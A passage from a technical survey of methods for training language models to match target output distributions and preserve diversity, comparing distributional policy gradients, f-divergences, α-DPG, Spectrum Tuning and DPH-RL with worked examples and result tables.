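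Many distributions satisfy such constraints, including one that repeats the same two texts forever. Khalifa and colleagues choose the one with the smallest KL divergence from the original model, a(x). It has the form

p(x) = a(x) · exp(Σ λ_i φ_i(x)) / Z

The method finds the numbers λ_i by sampling texts from the original model, weighting each text by the exponential factor, and adjusting the λ_i until the weighted averages match the desired ones.

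In one experiment, a version of GPT-2 trained on Wikipedia biographies wrote about women 7.4% of the time. To reach 50%, biographies of women must become 12.5 times as likely relative to the rest, which requires λ = 2.53. This is exponential tilting again, with λφ in place of r/β. The difference is that developers set the proportion and solve for λ, instead of setting β and accepting whatever proportions result.

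The method changes only what the constraints cover. Dymetman (2026) explains in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that, for a yes-or-no constraint, the least-changed distribution is the original model's distribution with invalid outputs removed and the rest rescaled. A 9:1 ratio between two valid answers therefore stays 9:1 here too, unless developers add a constraint on it.

### Weighting samples by target over policy

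The formula for p gives the relative probability of any two texts, but it doesn't provide a way to write one. Khalifa and colleagues therefore train a policy to approximate p. With samples from p, they could use ordinary supervised training. The distributional policy gradient, which they adapted from earlier work, achieves the same average update with samples from another distribution q, usually the original model or a recent copy of the policy. Each sample contributes

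[p(x) / q(x)] · ∇ log π(x)

where ∇ log π(x) is the change in the model's parameters that most increases the probability of x. The ratio p(x)/q(x) is an importance weight. It is large for texts that q produces too rarely and small for those it produces too often. Z affects only the overall size of the steps, so it needn't be known to compute their direction.

Suppose the policy outputs heads 90% of the time and the target is 50%. Heads gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and tails a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. In a sample of 90 heads and 10 tails, each side has a total weight of 50, so the weighted sample looks like one from a fair coin. The table shows what happens when tails starts out rarer.

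| Policy's probability of tails | Weight of heads | Weight of tails | Standard deviation of weights | Batches of 64 flips without tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.56 | 5 | 1.3 | 0.1% |
| 1% | 0.51 | 50 | 4.9 | 53% |
| 0.1% | 0.50 | 500 | 15.8 | 94% |

The average weight is always 1, but when the policy produces tails only 0.1% of the time, the individual weights are very unequal. Most batches contain only heads, and training on them makes heads slightly more likely. Occasionally a batch includes a single tails, whose weight of 500 causes a large update in the other direction. The updates are correct on average, but any one of them may be far off. If tails is never sampled, training provides no direct signal to make it more likely.

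*Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) reduces the noise by subtracting the average weight from every sample's weight, and also extends the update to other f-divergences. After the subtraction, a flip of heads lowers the probability of heads, so a batch without tails no longer pushes the model in the wrong direction, though it still contains no tails to reinforce.

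Khalifa and colleagues' experiments used GPT-2 and are now mainly of historical interest, but one illustrates the difference between sampling from a target and maximising a score. They trained GPT-2 with different methods to write very positive sentences, then drew 10,000 samples from each trained model. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty produced one sentence, thanking readers for supporting journalism, 4,418 times and another 3,560 times. When the reward was the unnormalised target probability, every sample was the journalism sentence, because repeating the most probable text maximises that reward. The published examples from the distributional method each occurred once.

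The biography experiments tested constraints on averages. The table gives the share of biographies with each feature. The results for the four professions come from a single run.

| Feature | Before | Target | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 7.4% | 50% | 36.7% |
| Science | 1.5% | 40% | 20.1% |
| Art | 10.9% | 40% | 31.6% |
| Business | 10.9% | 10% | 10.2% |
| Sports | 19.5% | 10% | 11.9% |

The policy came close to the target for business and sports, which had to become rarer, but fell short on every feature that had to become more common. Science, the rarest feature at the start, moved only about halfway to its target. When Khalifa and colleagues set a target of 100% scientists and 50% women, 74.7% of the biographies were about scientists and 28.8% were about women. This pattern matches the coin example, but too few features were tested to establish the cause.

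### Supervised training on listed outputs

If developers can list the acceptable outputs, they don't need to wait for the policy to produce them. Zhang, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models*, train on the loss

−Σ p\*(y|x) · log π(y|x), summed over every listed output y

where p\* is the desired distribution. (Yiming Zhang is the first author of both this paper and *NoveltyBench*.) Minimising this loss also minimises the forward KL from p\* to the policy. Tails now contributes at every step, even if the policy would never have said it. The only technical condition is that no output may be the beginning of another, as "1" is of "10", and an end marker after each output takes care of that.

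Before training, the models were poor at choosing randomly when asked. Asked for a random number from 1 to 10, Gemma-7B and Llama-2-13B chose five more than 60% of the time, and neither they nor Mistral-7B produced all ten numbers in 1,000 attempts. After training, the entropy of each model's answers was between 2.28 and 2.30, compared with 2.30 for a perfectly even choice.

Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-2 on 200 first names drawn from US birth records. The number of different names it gave in 1,000 attempts rose from 129 to 490, compared with 714 in a sample of 1,000 from the birth records. Most of the trained model's answers were not among the 200, so it had evidently learned to vary its choice of names as well as to repeat those in the list.

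The training also transferred between tasks. Zhang and colleagues trained models on five of six tasks, which included choosing fruits, dates and occupations, and tested them on the sixth. Entropy on the sixth task rose well above the original models' level, though for fruits and African countries it stayed clearly lower than when models were trained on the task itself.

A further test shows that variety transfers more readily than particular proportions. The original Llama-2 wrote 1,000 fictional biographies, of which 966 were about women, 764 gave 1985 as the birth year and 284 used the name Evelyn. After the model was trained on the six simple tasks, only 11 used the name Evelyn, but 762 were still about women and 211 gave 1985 as the birth year. To balance these details, Zhang and colleagues had to train another copy on 210 sets of details with roughly even proportions. Of its 1,000 biographies,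 487 were about women and 478 about men.

The method suits numbers, names and survey answers. It doesn't apply directly to the question about the friend's rent, because nobody can list every acceptable reply and assign each a probability.

### Learning from samples of many distributions

Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, avoid writing out probabilities by training on samples. They gathered more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, including opinion surveys, poems in a given format and draws from numerical distributions. A training sequence contains a description of the task followed by many outputs from the same source in random order. Some tasks also give an input, such as a survey question, before each output. The model learns only from the outputs, as follows:

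1. For the first output, it has only the description to go on. The best prediction spreads probability over everything that fits, in the proportions that are typical of the source.
2. For later outputs, it can also use the earlier ones. If the first few numbers are all near 50, it should expect another number near 50.
3. In 20% of sequences the description is missing, and the model has to infer the task from the examples.

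Cross-entropy on samples trains the model to estimate the distribution they came from, as long as it doesn't memorise them. Sorensen and colleagues therefore train for only one pass through the data. They also start from the pretrained model rather than the finished assistant.

One reason for that choice is that ordinary post-training made models worse at adjusting to examples. In 76 comparisons across three model families, the instruction-tuned version was significantly less accurate than the pretrained one in 35 and more accurate in only 7. But it was better in 8 of 24 comparisons on general tests of knowledge and ability, and worse in 2. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may create expectations too strong for a few examples to override.

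On multiple-choice tasks from sources not used in training, Spectrum Tuning gave the correct answers more probability than the pretrained model did in 14 of 15 comparisons and tied in the other. It seldom changed which answer the model ranked first, and accuracy improved in only three comparisons and fell in two.

### Stating a distribution and sampling from it

A model may identify a distribution correctly and still not sample from it accurately. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) described a coin with a 0.5% chance of heads to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and asked for one flip. The model gave heads a probability of 67.8%. Because the error was in the model's probabilities, drawing more samples would not have corrected it. Yet for five of six common families of distributions, the same model could name the family and its parameters correctly at least 90% of the time.

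GRPO looks well suited to matching a target distribution because the frequencies in each group of rollouts can be compared with the target, but the rewards must differ within the group. If every rollout gets the same reward for the whole group's closeness to the target, every advantage is zero. Arabi and colleagues tried splitting 256 rollouts into four groups and comparing the groups' scores, but this didn't reduce the typical error on the training distributions.

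Their solution, the witness advantage, gives each rollout its own score:

A_i = 2 · (q(x_i) − share of the other rollouts with outcome x_i)

Here q is the target probability, which is 0.5 for a fair coin. In a group of nine heads and one tails, each heads rollout is compared with nine others, eight of them heads, and scores 2 · (0.5 − 0.89) = −0.78. The tails rollout is compared with nine heads and scores +1. GRPO then subtracts the group average of −0.6, which leaves −0.18 for each heads and +1.6 for the tails.

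The formula leaves out the rollout it is scoring because counting it would push the policy towards fewer outcomes. Arabi and colleagues prove that, before GRPO subtracts the average reward, the expected update reduces the sum of squared differences between the policy's probabilities and the target's. Subtracting the average shifts the best policy by at most 1.6 percentage points when the group has 64 rollouts. They don't divide by the standard deviation as GRPO does, because that would hide how far the policy is from the target.

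The witness advantage can't grow to 500 as an importance weight can, so single samples cause less noise, but the policy recovers rare outcomes more slowly. In one example, the target is a fair coin, the policy outputs tails 0.1% of the time, and each side has one adjustable score. Importance weighting then changes the scores about 250 times as fast on average as the witness advantage does. With groups of 64 samples, 94% of groups contain no tails, and every advantage in those groups is zero.

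The size of the advantage also matters. Arabi and colleagues tested a version that kept only its sign, +1 for outcomes that were too rare and −1 for those that were too common. It worked about as well on most distributions but failed on Zipf distributions, which have many unlikely outcomes. An outcome with a target probability of 0.1% is either absent from the other 63 rollouts or already too common among them. The same is true of an outcome with a target of 1%, so both get the same sign for the same count.

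### How well the training transfers

Arabi and colleagues measured error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities and ranges from 0 to 1. They then subtracted the error that a perfect sampler would show with the same number of draws. The table gives the median of this excess error, along with accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and IFEval, a test of following instructions. The first two columns omit Zipf distributions.

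| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Training distributions | New parameters | New families | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.477 | 0.483 | 0.589 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Supervised cross-entropy | 0.053 | 0.094 | 0.406 | 48.2% | 28.1% |
| Witness advantage | 0.101 | 0.161 | 0.376 | 58.3% | 52.8% |

Supervised training matched familiar kinds of distribution more closely but damaged the model's other abilities. The comparison is not quite fair, because the supervised run had no KL penalty and a learning rate five times as high. Arabi and colleagues acknowledge that the damage came from their settings as well as the objective. Zhang and colleagues, who trained less than 0.1% of the parameters for at most 50 steps, reported no substantial loss of general ability.

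Methods without training helped much less. The best, which chose a temperature for each target using the right answer, lowered the error on new families only to 0.478. Some distributions may also be hard to reach by prompting. Wang, Zhu and Shi (2025), in *Distribution Prompting*, searched for prompts that would produce a given next-token distribution and found moderate entropy harder to achieve than very low or very high entropy.

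Training with an entropy bonus, which rewards variety without reference to the target, raised the model's excess error on the training distributions from 0.477 to 0.663. Before any training, the model's draws were already far too spread out for some families of distributions.

The 36% reduction in error on new families is weaker evidence of transfer than it appears. The group-level reward that failed on the training distributions also reduced this error by 25–31%, and the margins of error overlapped. Training on a single distribution reduced it by 33%, although error rose on two of the five new families. Some of the improvement must therefore come from something simpler than reading a new description and following it. The results for new parameters are more convincing because the witness advantage beat the group-level reward there in all three runs.

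Arabi and colleagues also trained the model to draw answers to survey questions and balls from urns, with the proportions stated in the prompt.

| Task | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Urns | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| Opinions by country | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Book preferences by demographic group (not in training) | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| Urns and opinions without stated proportions | 0.31 | 0.11 |

In the last row, the model had to work out the proportions from the balls in the urn or the respondent's country, so it had learned to do more than copy probabilities from the prompt. This training lowered the MMLU score by 2.1 points. All the trained models had 1.5 billion parameters and chose from a finite set of outcomes, at most six in these tasks. Arabi and colleagues suggest that a measure of similarity between responses could extend the method to free text, but they haven't tested this.

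### Who chooses the proportions

Researchers have to choose the target themselves, because none of these methods can determine whether it is the right one. Zhang and colleagues had to decide whether a random first name meant one drawn with equal probability from all names or one drawn in proportion to its frequency among newborns. They used frequencies from US births in 2022, and Nigerian births would have produced a different policy. Khalifa and colleagues set a target of 50% women for their biographies, based on what the model ought to write rather than an estimate of what Wikipedia contains.

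Choosing a target is harder when it represents a population's opinions. Suppose 80% of people in a country of 10 million would lend a friend the rent, and 30% would in a country of 90 million. The target is 55% if each country counts equally and 35% if each person does. A developer could also count only the model's users, or only the people who rated its answers. Any of these targets could be called representative, and low error after training would show only that the policy had matched the chosen one.

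Stating the proportions in the prompt, as Arabi and colleagues do, lets users make this choice for each task. Otherwise the developer makes it for everyone during training. The right choice also depends on the purpose. If 20% of a population believes a false claim about vaccines, a policy that matches the population will repeat the claim one time in five. A researcher simulating a survey wants that result, but a patient asking about vaccines does not.

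### Matching a population and acting as one member

Measures that score each question separately can't detect whether a model's answers reflect a consistent character, or whether they combine the way a population's answers do. Suppose half the people in a population would lend money to both a friend and a cousin, and the other half would refuse both. A policy that draws each answer separately from a 50:50 split matches the population on each question, but half of its simulated people would lend to one and refuse the other, which nobody in the population would do.

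Sorensen and colleagues address this by including tasks in which all the answers in a sequence come from one person. In the example, the ideal policy gives each answer to the first question a probability of 50%. After the first answer, it gives the matching answer to the second question a probability of 100%. The results below are for Gemma-3-12B on individual respondents to the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey that the training data didn't include. The typical probability is the geometric mean implied by the published loss.

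| Version | Correct predictions | Typical probability of the person's actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 42.1% | 22% |
| Instruction-tuned | 40.4% | 2% |
| Spectrum Tuning | 42.6% | 26% |

The three versions correctly predicted about the same number of answers, but the instruction-tuned one was far too confident in its guesses and gave little probability to other answers. Spectrum Tuning largely avoided this overconfidence, though it still mispredicted more than half of the answers. Persona simulation, in which a model speaks as one person for a whole conversation, requires more than predicting survey answers, because two people who give the same answers may reason and talk quite differently.

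## How the choice of divergence affects variety

A policy seldom matches its target exactly, so developers also have to choose how to measure the remaining mismatch. Two measures that are both zero for a perfect match can rank imperfect policies in opposite orders, because a missing kind of answer adds little to one and a lot to the other. The choice can therefore affect how many kinds of answer the policy still produces after training, although researchers disagree about how much.

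### Three divergences and two modes

Most of the measures in use are f-divergences. For a policy π and a target p, the definition is

D_f(π ‖ p) = Σ p(y) · f(π(y)/p(y)), summed over all responses y

where f, the generator, is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Its input t = π(y)/p(y) is how many times as common a response is under the policy as under the target. Each choice of f gives a different divergence:

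| Divergence | Generator f(t) |
|---|---|
| Forward KL, KL(p ‖ π) | −log t |
| Reverse KL, KL(π ‖ p) | t log t |
| Jensen–Shannon | ½ · [t log t − (t + 1) log((t + 1)/2)] |

Jensen–Shannon divergence averages the KL divergences of the policy and the target from their midpoint. Some papers add the two divergences instead of averaging them.

Suppose the target for the question about the friend's rent gives "lend it, with a written date" and "refuse, and help her find a grant" 50% each. As the policy loses the second answer, the divergences change as follows:

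| Policy | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90 / 10 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| 99 / 1 | 0.64 | 1.61 | 0.19 |
| 99.9 / 0.1 | 0.69 | 2.76 | 0.21 |
| 100 / 0 | 0.69 | infinite | 0.22 |

Reverse KL averages over the policy's own samples, so an answer the policy never gives drops out of the average. Omitting an answer that holds half the target's probability adds at most log 2, or 0.69, to the divergence, and omitting a mode that holds 1% adds only 0.01. Forward KL averages over the target's samples, so the answer with half the target's probability still makes up half the samples. Its contribution grows without limit as the policy's probability for it approaches zero.

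The ranking of the divergences reverses when the policy outputs an answer to which the target gives zero probability. If the policy outputs "buy her lottery tickets" 1% of the time and splits the rest evenly between the two good answers, the forward KL is 0.01 and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.003, but the reverse KL is infinite. Researchers therefore call reverse KL mode-seeking and forward KL mass-covering.

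All three divergences are zero only when the policy equals the target, so minimising any of them gives the same policy if the model can represent the target and training succeeds. Go and colleagues say the choice may still matter because the model may be unable to represent the target, in which case each divergence leads to a different approximation. They add that some divergences may be easier than others to minimise by gradient descent.

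### A reward from each divergence

The method of Go and colleagues, f-DPG, extends the distributional policy gradient to any f-divergence. As before, w = p(x)/π(x) is a sample's importance weight. Their main theorem gives the gradient of D_f(π ‖ p) as the average over the policy's samples of

f′(π(x)/p(x)) · ∇ log π(x)

This is the usual reinforcement-learning update with −f′(π(x)/p(x)) as the reward. It is a pseudo-reward because it changes with the policy's probabilities. The table shows its value for a text that the policy produces far too rarely (w = 500), too rarely (w = 5) or too often (w = 0.56), and for one that has zero probability under the target (w = 0). The table omits the additive constant in the reverse-KL formula, which doesn't affect the average update, and the factor of ½ in the Jensen–Shannon formula.

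| Divergence | Pseudo-reward | w = 500 | w = 5 | w = 0.56 | w = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | w | 500 | 5 | 0.56 | 0 |
| Reverse KL | log w | 6.2 | 1.6 | −0.59 | −∞ |
| Jensen–Shannon | log((1 + w)/2) | 5.5 | 1.1 | −0.25 | −0.69 |
| Total variation | +0.5 or −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

A single rare text can dominate a batch under forward KL, and a text that the target almost excludes can dominate it in the opposite direction under reverse KL. Jensen–Shannon moderates both extremes. Total variation uses only the sign of the error, so it is robust to outliers but noisy near the target, where even small errors get the full ±0.5.

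Go and colleagues compared these four divergences on thirteen tasks, mostly with a 117-million-parameter GPT-2, so the results are mainly of historical interest. In one task, the target was the exponentially tilted distribution of ordinary KL-regularised training, with a classifier's log-probability of positive sentiment as the reward and β = 0.1. Reverse KL, which here amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning, produced the most positive text, but with low entropy. It did not reduce any of the other three divergences, while the other methods reduced all four.

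In another task, every text had to contain a chosen word. The rarest, "Wikileaks", appeared in about 8 of every million texts from the original model, so at the start of training a text containing it had an importance weight of about 125,000. Averaged over four such words, training with forward KL did worse than every alternative, even when results were measured by forward KL. Larger batches reduced the noise in its updates but didn't remove the disadvantage.

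Across the tasks, reverse KL tended to give high reward and low diversity, forward KL tended to give low reward and high diversity, and Jensen–Shannon balanced the two. This pattern held as the model grew to 1.5 billion parameters. But "diversity" here mainly meant entropy per token, which can fall without the outputs becoming less varied in meaning. In one version of the word task, reverse KL lowered the entropy, although Go and colleagues found no significant difference in diversity among the sentences.

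In another test, the policy had the same architecture as the target model and could therefore match it exactly. With reverse KL, entropy dropped sharply early in training, then recovered as the policy spread to the rest of the target distribution. Stopping training at the low point would have left a collapsed model.

### When the target contains only correct answers

For a checker that awards 1 or 0, a natural target is the filtered model, the original model restricted to correct answers. Reverse KL to this target is infinite for any ordinary language model, as Dymetman explains in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*. A softmax gives every token some probability, so the policy always has some chance of writing a wrong answer, to which the target assigns zero probability. Reverse KL therefore can't rank a policy that errs once in a billion attempts above one that errs half the time.

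Ordinary KL-regularised training avoids this by using a softer target, in which wrong answers keep a little probability. If the original model is right with probability A, the softer target is right with probability

μ = A · exp(1/β) / (1 − A + A · exp(1/β))

As β approaches zero, this target approaches the filtered model. Dymetman suggests that developers choose μ and calculate β from it, because the same β produces targets with different accuracy for different original models. A target that is right 90% of the time requires β = 0.23 if the original model is right 10% of the time, and β = 0.45 if the original model is right half the time.

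A small β is harmless if the policy can reach the target. If it can't, training has to choose among imperfect policies, and the objective then gives great weight to small differences in accuracy. For two policies π₁ and π₂ with accuracies μ₁ and μ₂, π₂ has the higher objective when

(μ₂ − μ₁)/β > KL(π₂ ‖ π_ref) − KL(π₁ ‖ π_ref)

Dymetman gives an example with five possible outputs, three of them correct. One policy is right 93% of the time and produces the correct answers in the same proportions as the filtered model. Another is right 98% of the time but gives a single answer 88% of the time. Their KL divergences differ by about 0.78, so the narrower policy scores higher on the KL-penalized objective whenever β is below about 0.064, as it would be at *DeepSeekMath*'s setting of 0.04.

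In a second example, small enough to compute exactly, training makes this choice. The outputs are sequences of three digits, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence is correct if its first and last digits match. The policy chooses the last digit based only on the middle one, so it can't enforce the rule in general, but it can satisfy it by repeating one digit throughout the sequence. At β = 0.2, the trained policy produced 000, 111 or 222 in 97% of cases. At β = 0.1, it produced 000 in 97% of cases, although the filtered model spreads its probability over all nine correct sequences.

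The policy with the lowest forward KL covered all nine sequences but was right only 39% of the time, compared with 35% for the original model. Dymetman emphasises how much closer it came to the filtered model, but its accuracy barely improved. Under such a tight restriction, the choice of divergence only determines how the policy fails.

It is uncertain how far this applies to large models. Dymetman cites proofs that some simple rules define filtered distributions that no standard language model can represent, but a large network is far less restricted than a policy that conditions only on the previous digit. He also reports that when β was small, even an unrestricted policy, which could represent the filtered model exactly, collapsed to a single answer because the strong early pressure towards correctness acted before the policy could spread probability across other answers. Starting from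 a policy trained with a moderate β reduced the problem considerably, so the collapse was partly due to the path of training.

### Trading precision for coverage

Developers can aim at the filtered model directly by using a divergence that stays finite. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, use α-divergences, a family that runs from forward KL (α near 0) to reverse KL (α near 1). Dymetman is a co-author. Their method, α-DPG, works as follows for each problem:

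1. The policy samples a group of answers, and a checker marks each one right or wrong.
2. The algorithm estimates the original model's success rate Z on the problem by reweighting the same samples.
3. A correct answer's target probability is its probability under the original model divided by Z. A wrong answer's is zero.
4. With w as the ratio of target to policy probability, each answer receives the pseudo-reward w^(1−α) − 1, up to a maximum of 10.
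5. The algorithm subtracts the average pseudo-reward of the other answers in the group and updates the policy.

The table gives the pseudo-reward before the subtraction in step 5. It shows why α acts as a dial.

| α | Correct but too rare (w = 5) | Correct but too common (w = 0.56) | Wrong (w = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +4.00 | −0.44 | −1 |
| 0.25 | +2.34 | −0.36 | −1 |
| 0.5 | +1.24 | −0.25 | −1 |
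| 0.999 | +0.002 | −0.001 | −1 |

At α = 0.999, correct answers get almost equal credit, and the method is nearly the same as rewarding correctness alone. At α = 0.25, a neglected correct answer gets a large bonus, but the difference in credit between an overused correct answer and a wrong one is smaller. Without the cap of 10, training is unstable at α of about 0.5 or below, but the cap also slows the recovery of very rare answers. For example, at α = 0, an answer with a weight of 500 gets no more credit than one with a weight of 11.

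Kruszewski and colleagues tested the method on formal theorem proving in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of a proof. They trained DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model, on about 10,000 problems and tested it on 200 others. They measured precision by pass@1 and coverage by pass@256.

The GRPO baseline was much more precise than the original model, but the original overtook it at around 16 attempts. The α-DPG models were mostly on or near the precision–coverage frontier, where no tested method did better on one measure without doing worse on the other. At α = 0.25, the model had the best coverage of any method and was considerably more precise than the original. At α = 0.995 and above, the α-DPG models matched the reinforcement-learning methods on precision and usually kept more coverage, though one of those methods, ReMax, had better coverage with slightly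 lower precision.

Both GRPO and α = 0.999 made many medium-difficulty problems easy, but left some previously solvable problems with no correct proof in 256 attempts. With α = 0.25, fewer problems became easy, but only three previously solvable problems went unsolved. GRPO with a strong reverse-KL penalty (β = 0.1) was similarly conservative in this respect, although α = 0.25 had better pass@k overall.

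Kruszewski and colleagues also measured variety in the proofs' tactics (the commands that break a goal into simpler ones) and premises (the earlier theorems that a proof uses). This variety reflects differences in method more closely than token entropy does. Models with more varied tactics and premises generally had higher pass@256 and lower pass@1. On one problem they examined closely, the GRPO-trained model wrote the same proof in all 16 attempts.

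This is the cleanest evidence that the choice of divergence affects variety in practice, because the target stayed the same while α changed. But it comes from one model and one kind of task, in which a checker can verify every answer and a user may be willing to make 256 attempts.

### When the divergence is a penalty

So far the divergence has measured the distance to a fixed target. Most reinforcement learning uses it differently, as a penalty for leaving the reference model while a reward pulls the policy elsewhere:

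maximise E[r(y)] − β · D_f(π ‖ π_ref)

Changing f now changes the target itself. For a smooth generator, setting the derivative to zero shows that every response with some probability at the optimum satisfies

r(y) = β · f′(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + c

where c is the same for all responses to a prompt. With reverse KL, this is the formula from which DPO starts. *f-DPO*, a method that Chaoqi Wang and colleagues proposed in 2024, is the version for preference pairs. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, describe it as DPO with a general f-divergence in place of reverse KL. The constant c cancels between the two responses in a pair, just as the partition function does in DPO.

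If two responses have equal rewards, the formula requires f′ to take the same value for both. For all three divergences in the first table, this means both responses have the same ratio of policy to reference probability. The policy therefore keeps the reference model's 9:1 ratio under any of the three. This extends what GX-Chen and colleagues showed for the two directions of KL.

The choice of divergence does matter when rewards differ. In the earlier example, two equally common answers had rewards of 1 and 0.5. With β = 0.1, the better answer becomes 148 times as likely as the other under reverse KL, about 10 times under forward KL, and about 66,000 times under Jensen–Shannon. The Jensen–Shannon ratio is larger mainly because Jensen–Shannon values are smaller, about a quarter of the KL values close to the reference model. Raising β to 0.4 to compensate reduces the ratio to 34. Comparing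 two penalties at the same β can therefore be misleading.

### DPH-RL: rehearsing what the model already knows

Li and colleagues (a different group from the one behind DARLING) present DPH-RL, short for Diversity-Preserving Hybrid RL, as a change of penalty. It also changes the data on which the penalty acts:

1. Before training, the starting model answers each prompt eight times.
2. Prompts that it nearly always gets right form a "near-perfect" set. The threshold was six out of eight for Llama and seven for Qwen. The remaining prompts form an exploration set.
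3. For each near-perfect prompt, the model writes one more response, which the method stores if it is correct. Otherwise the prompt leaves the near-perfect set.
4. On exploration prompts, the policy trains with a GRPO-style loss and no penalty.
5. On near-perfect prompts, the policy trains only to keep its divergence from the starting model low, as measured on the stored responses.

DPH-F uses forward KL in the last step and DPH-JS uses Jensen–Shannon divergence. Since the starting model's responses and their probabilities don't change, the method doesn't need to run a reference model during training.

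For forward KL, the last step amounts to supervised training on the model's own correct answers. With enough of these answers, the training would fit the policy to the filtered model on those prompts. Kruszewski and colleagues note the same equivalence for their method when the samples come only from the original model. DPH-F is therefore closer to fitting a target than its description as a penalty suggests.

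Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries on the BIRD dataset, then tested it on BIRD, Spider (a different set of database questions) and mathematics. Neither the GRPO baseline nor DAPO, a GRPO variant with looser clipping, had a KL penalty. The figures for one answer come from greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step. The mathematics column shows pass@k averaged over six test sets.

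| Training | BIRD, one answer | BIRD, pass@16 | Spider, one answer | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| DAPO | 60.0 | 69.0 | 71.1 | 76.7 | 52.6 |
| Reverse-KL penalty | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| DPH-F | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| DPH-JS | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

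DPH-RL had the best single answers, and its clearest benefit was preserving skills the training didn't cover. In mathematics, both versions of DPH-RL stayed at about the starting model's level, while the other methods lost 8 to 12 points. On the two database sets, both kept more coverage than GRPO but still fell short of the starting model at pass@16. For each method, the researchers ran training three times and selected the model with the highest pass@16 on BIRD, so the BIRD figures are somewhat inflated for every method.

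When the models were trained on mathematics, the gains over GRPO were smaller but consistent. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DPH-JS reached an average pass@k of 70.7% over seven test sets, compared with 67.7% for GRPO, and an average single-sample accuracy of 42.3%, compared with 41.4%. With Llama, its pass@k was 54.2%, above GRPO's 51.8% but just below the starting model's 55.1%, and its single-sample accuracy was 22.1%, compared with 20.9% for GRPO.

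Li and colleagues identify reverse KL as a primary cause of collapse, but these results are mixed. On BIRD, the reverse-KL penalty kept more coverage than no penalty, and slightly more than DPH-F. On Spider, it equalled GRPO and beat DAPO. It was the worst only in mathematics. The reverse-KL run also differed from DPH-RL in more than the divergence, because it applied its penalty to fresh rollouts on every prompt, without the stored correct answers.

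A closer test used α-divergences on the stored responses, with the weight fixed at 0.01. Pass@16 on Spider rose from 80.1% near the reverse-KL end of the range to 83.6% near the forward-KL end, and forward KL itself reached 85.7%. The weight mattered about as much, with DPH-JS scoring 80.8% at a weight of 0.01 and 84.1% at 0.2, the setting in the table.

The gradients suggest why. Forward KL pushes up the probability of a stored response equally hard whether or not the policy has forgotten it. Jensen–Shannon doesn't push at all when the probability is unchanged. Its push peaks at about 0.12 times that of forward KL, when the probability has fallen to around 30% of its original value. Below that the push weakens, so it does little for a response that has almost disappeared. At equal weights, forward KL therefore provides much more rehearsal, and some of the trend in the α experiment may reflect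 the amount of rehearsal rather than the shape of the divergence.

The share of prompts used for rehearsal also involves a trade-off. When every prompt was in both sets, pass@16 on BIRD rose to 76.6%, above the starting model, but greedy accuracy fell to 57.4%, below GRPO. Li and colleagues recommend storing only prompts that the model answers correctly eight times out of eight, and keeping all eight responses. These made up 8% of the prompts, and rehearsing them gave 61.4% with one answer and 73.5% at pass@16.

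A separate test of variety used a model built to solve database problems in five styles, with 32 answers sampled per question and each answer's style identified from its opening words. After GRPO with a reverse-KL penalty, most answers were in a single style, while forward KL preserved considerably more of the styles. Different opening words may mark different methods or only different ways of introducing the same query, so the test doesn't show how much variety in meaning survived.

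### Does the divergence or the target decide?

Kruszewski and colleagues conclude that the divergence, not the target, causes the loss of diversity. GX-Chen and colleagues argue almost the reverse, that the loss comes from the target the objective specifies. Both groups start from the same mathematics, and much of their disagreement arises because they use the word "divergence" differently and judge diversity by different standards.

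GX-Chen and colleagues study the divergence as a penalty, which helps define the target. Kruszewski and colleagues hold the target constant and study the divergence used to fit the policy to it. Their experiment shows that how the policy is fitted affects coverage, which doesn't contradict a result about what perfect optimisation would produce. *Binary Rewards* is also about fitting a policy to a target it can't reach.

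The standards of diversity differ because the filtered model preserves whatever balance the original model had. Suppose the original model gives one correct answer 99 times as often as another. Kruszewski and colleagues would say that a policy that keeps this ratio has preserved the original diversity, while GX-Chen and colleagues would regard the policy's target as collapsed. Both views are reasonable, but for different uses. The rarer answer has a 92% chance of appearing at least once in 256 attempts at a proof, but less than a 10% chance when someone asks for ten pieces of advice.

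The claim that reverse KL causes collapse needs some qualification for these experiments, because neither of the main GRPO baselines had a KL penalty. Without that penalty, and with a checker that awards 1 or 0, every mixture of correct answers earns the maximum reward. The objective therefore doesn't favor any particular mixture, and the course of training determines which answers survive. In the Lean experiments, adding a strong reverse-KL penalty to GRPO helped preserve coverage. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* is consistent with this result, since it treats the KL penalty as counteracting collapse.

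Separating the penalty from the fit therefore settles most of the theoretical dispute, but it doesn't explain why the fit matters in a large model. The policy may be unable to represent the filtered model, or it may be able to but lose answers during training. Kruszewski and colleagues propose testing this by starting training with a low α and raising it gradually. If the final model kept more coverage than one trained at a high α throughout, the training path would be at least partly responsible for the loss. Dymetman's unrestricted policy collapsed less after a gentler start, which suggests that the path might matter.

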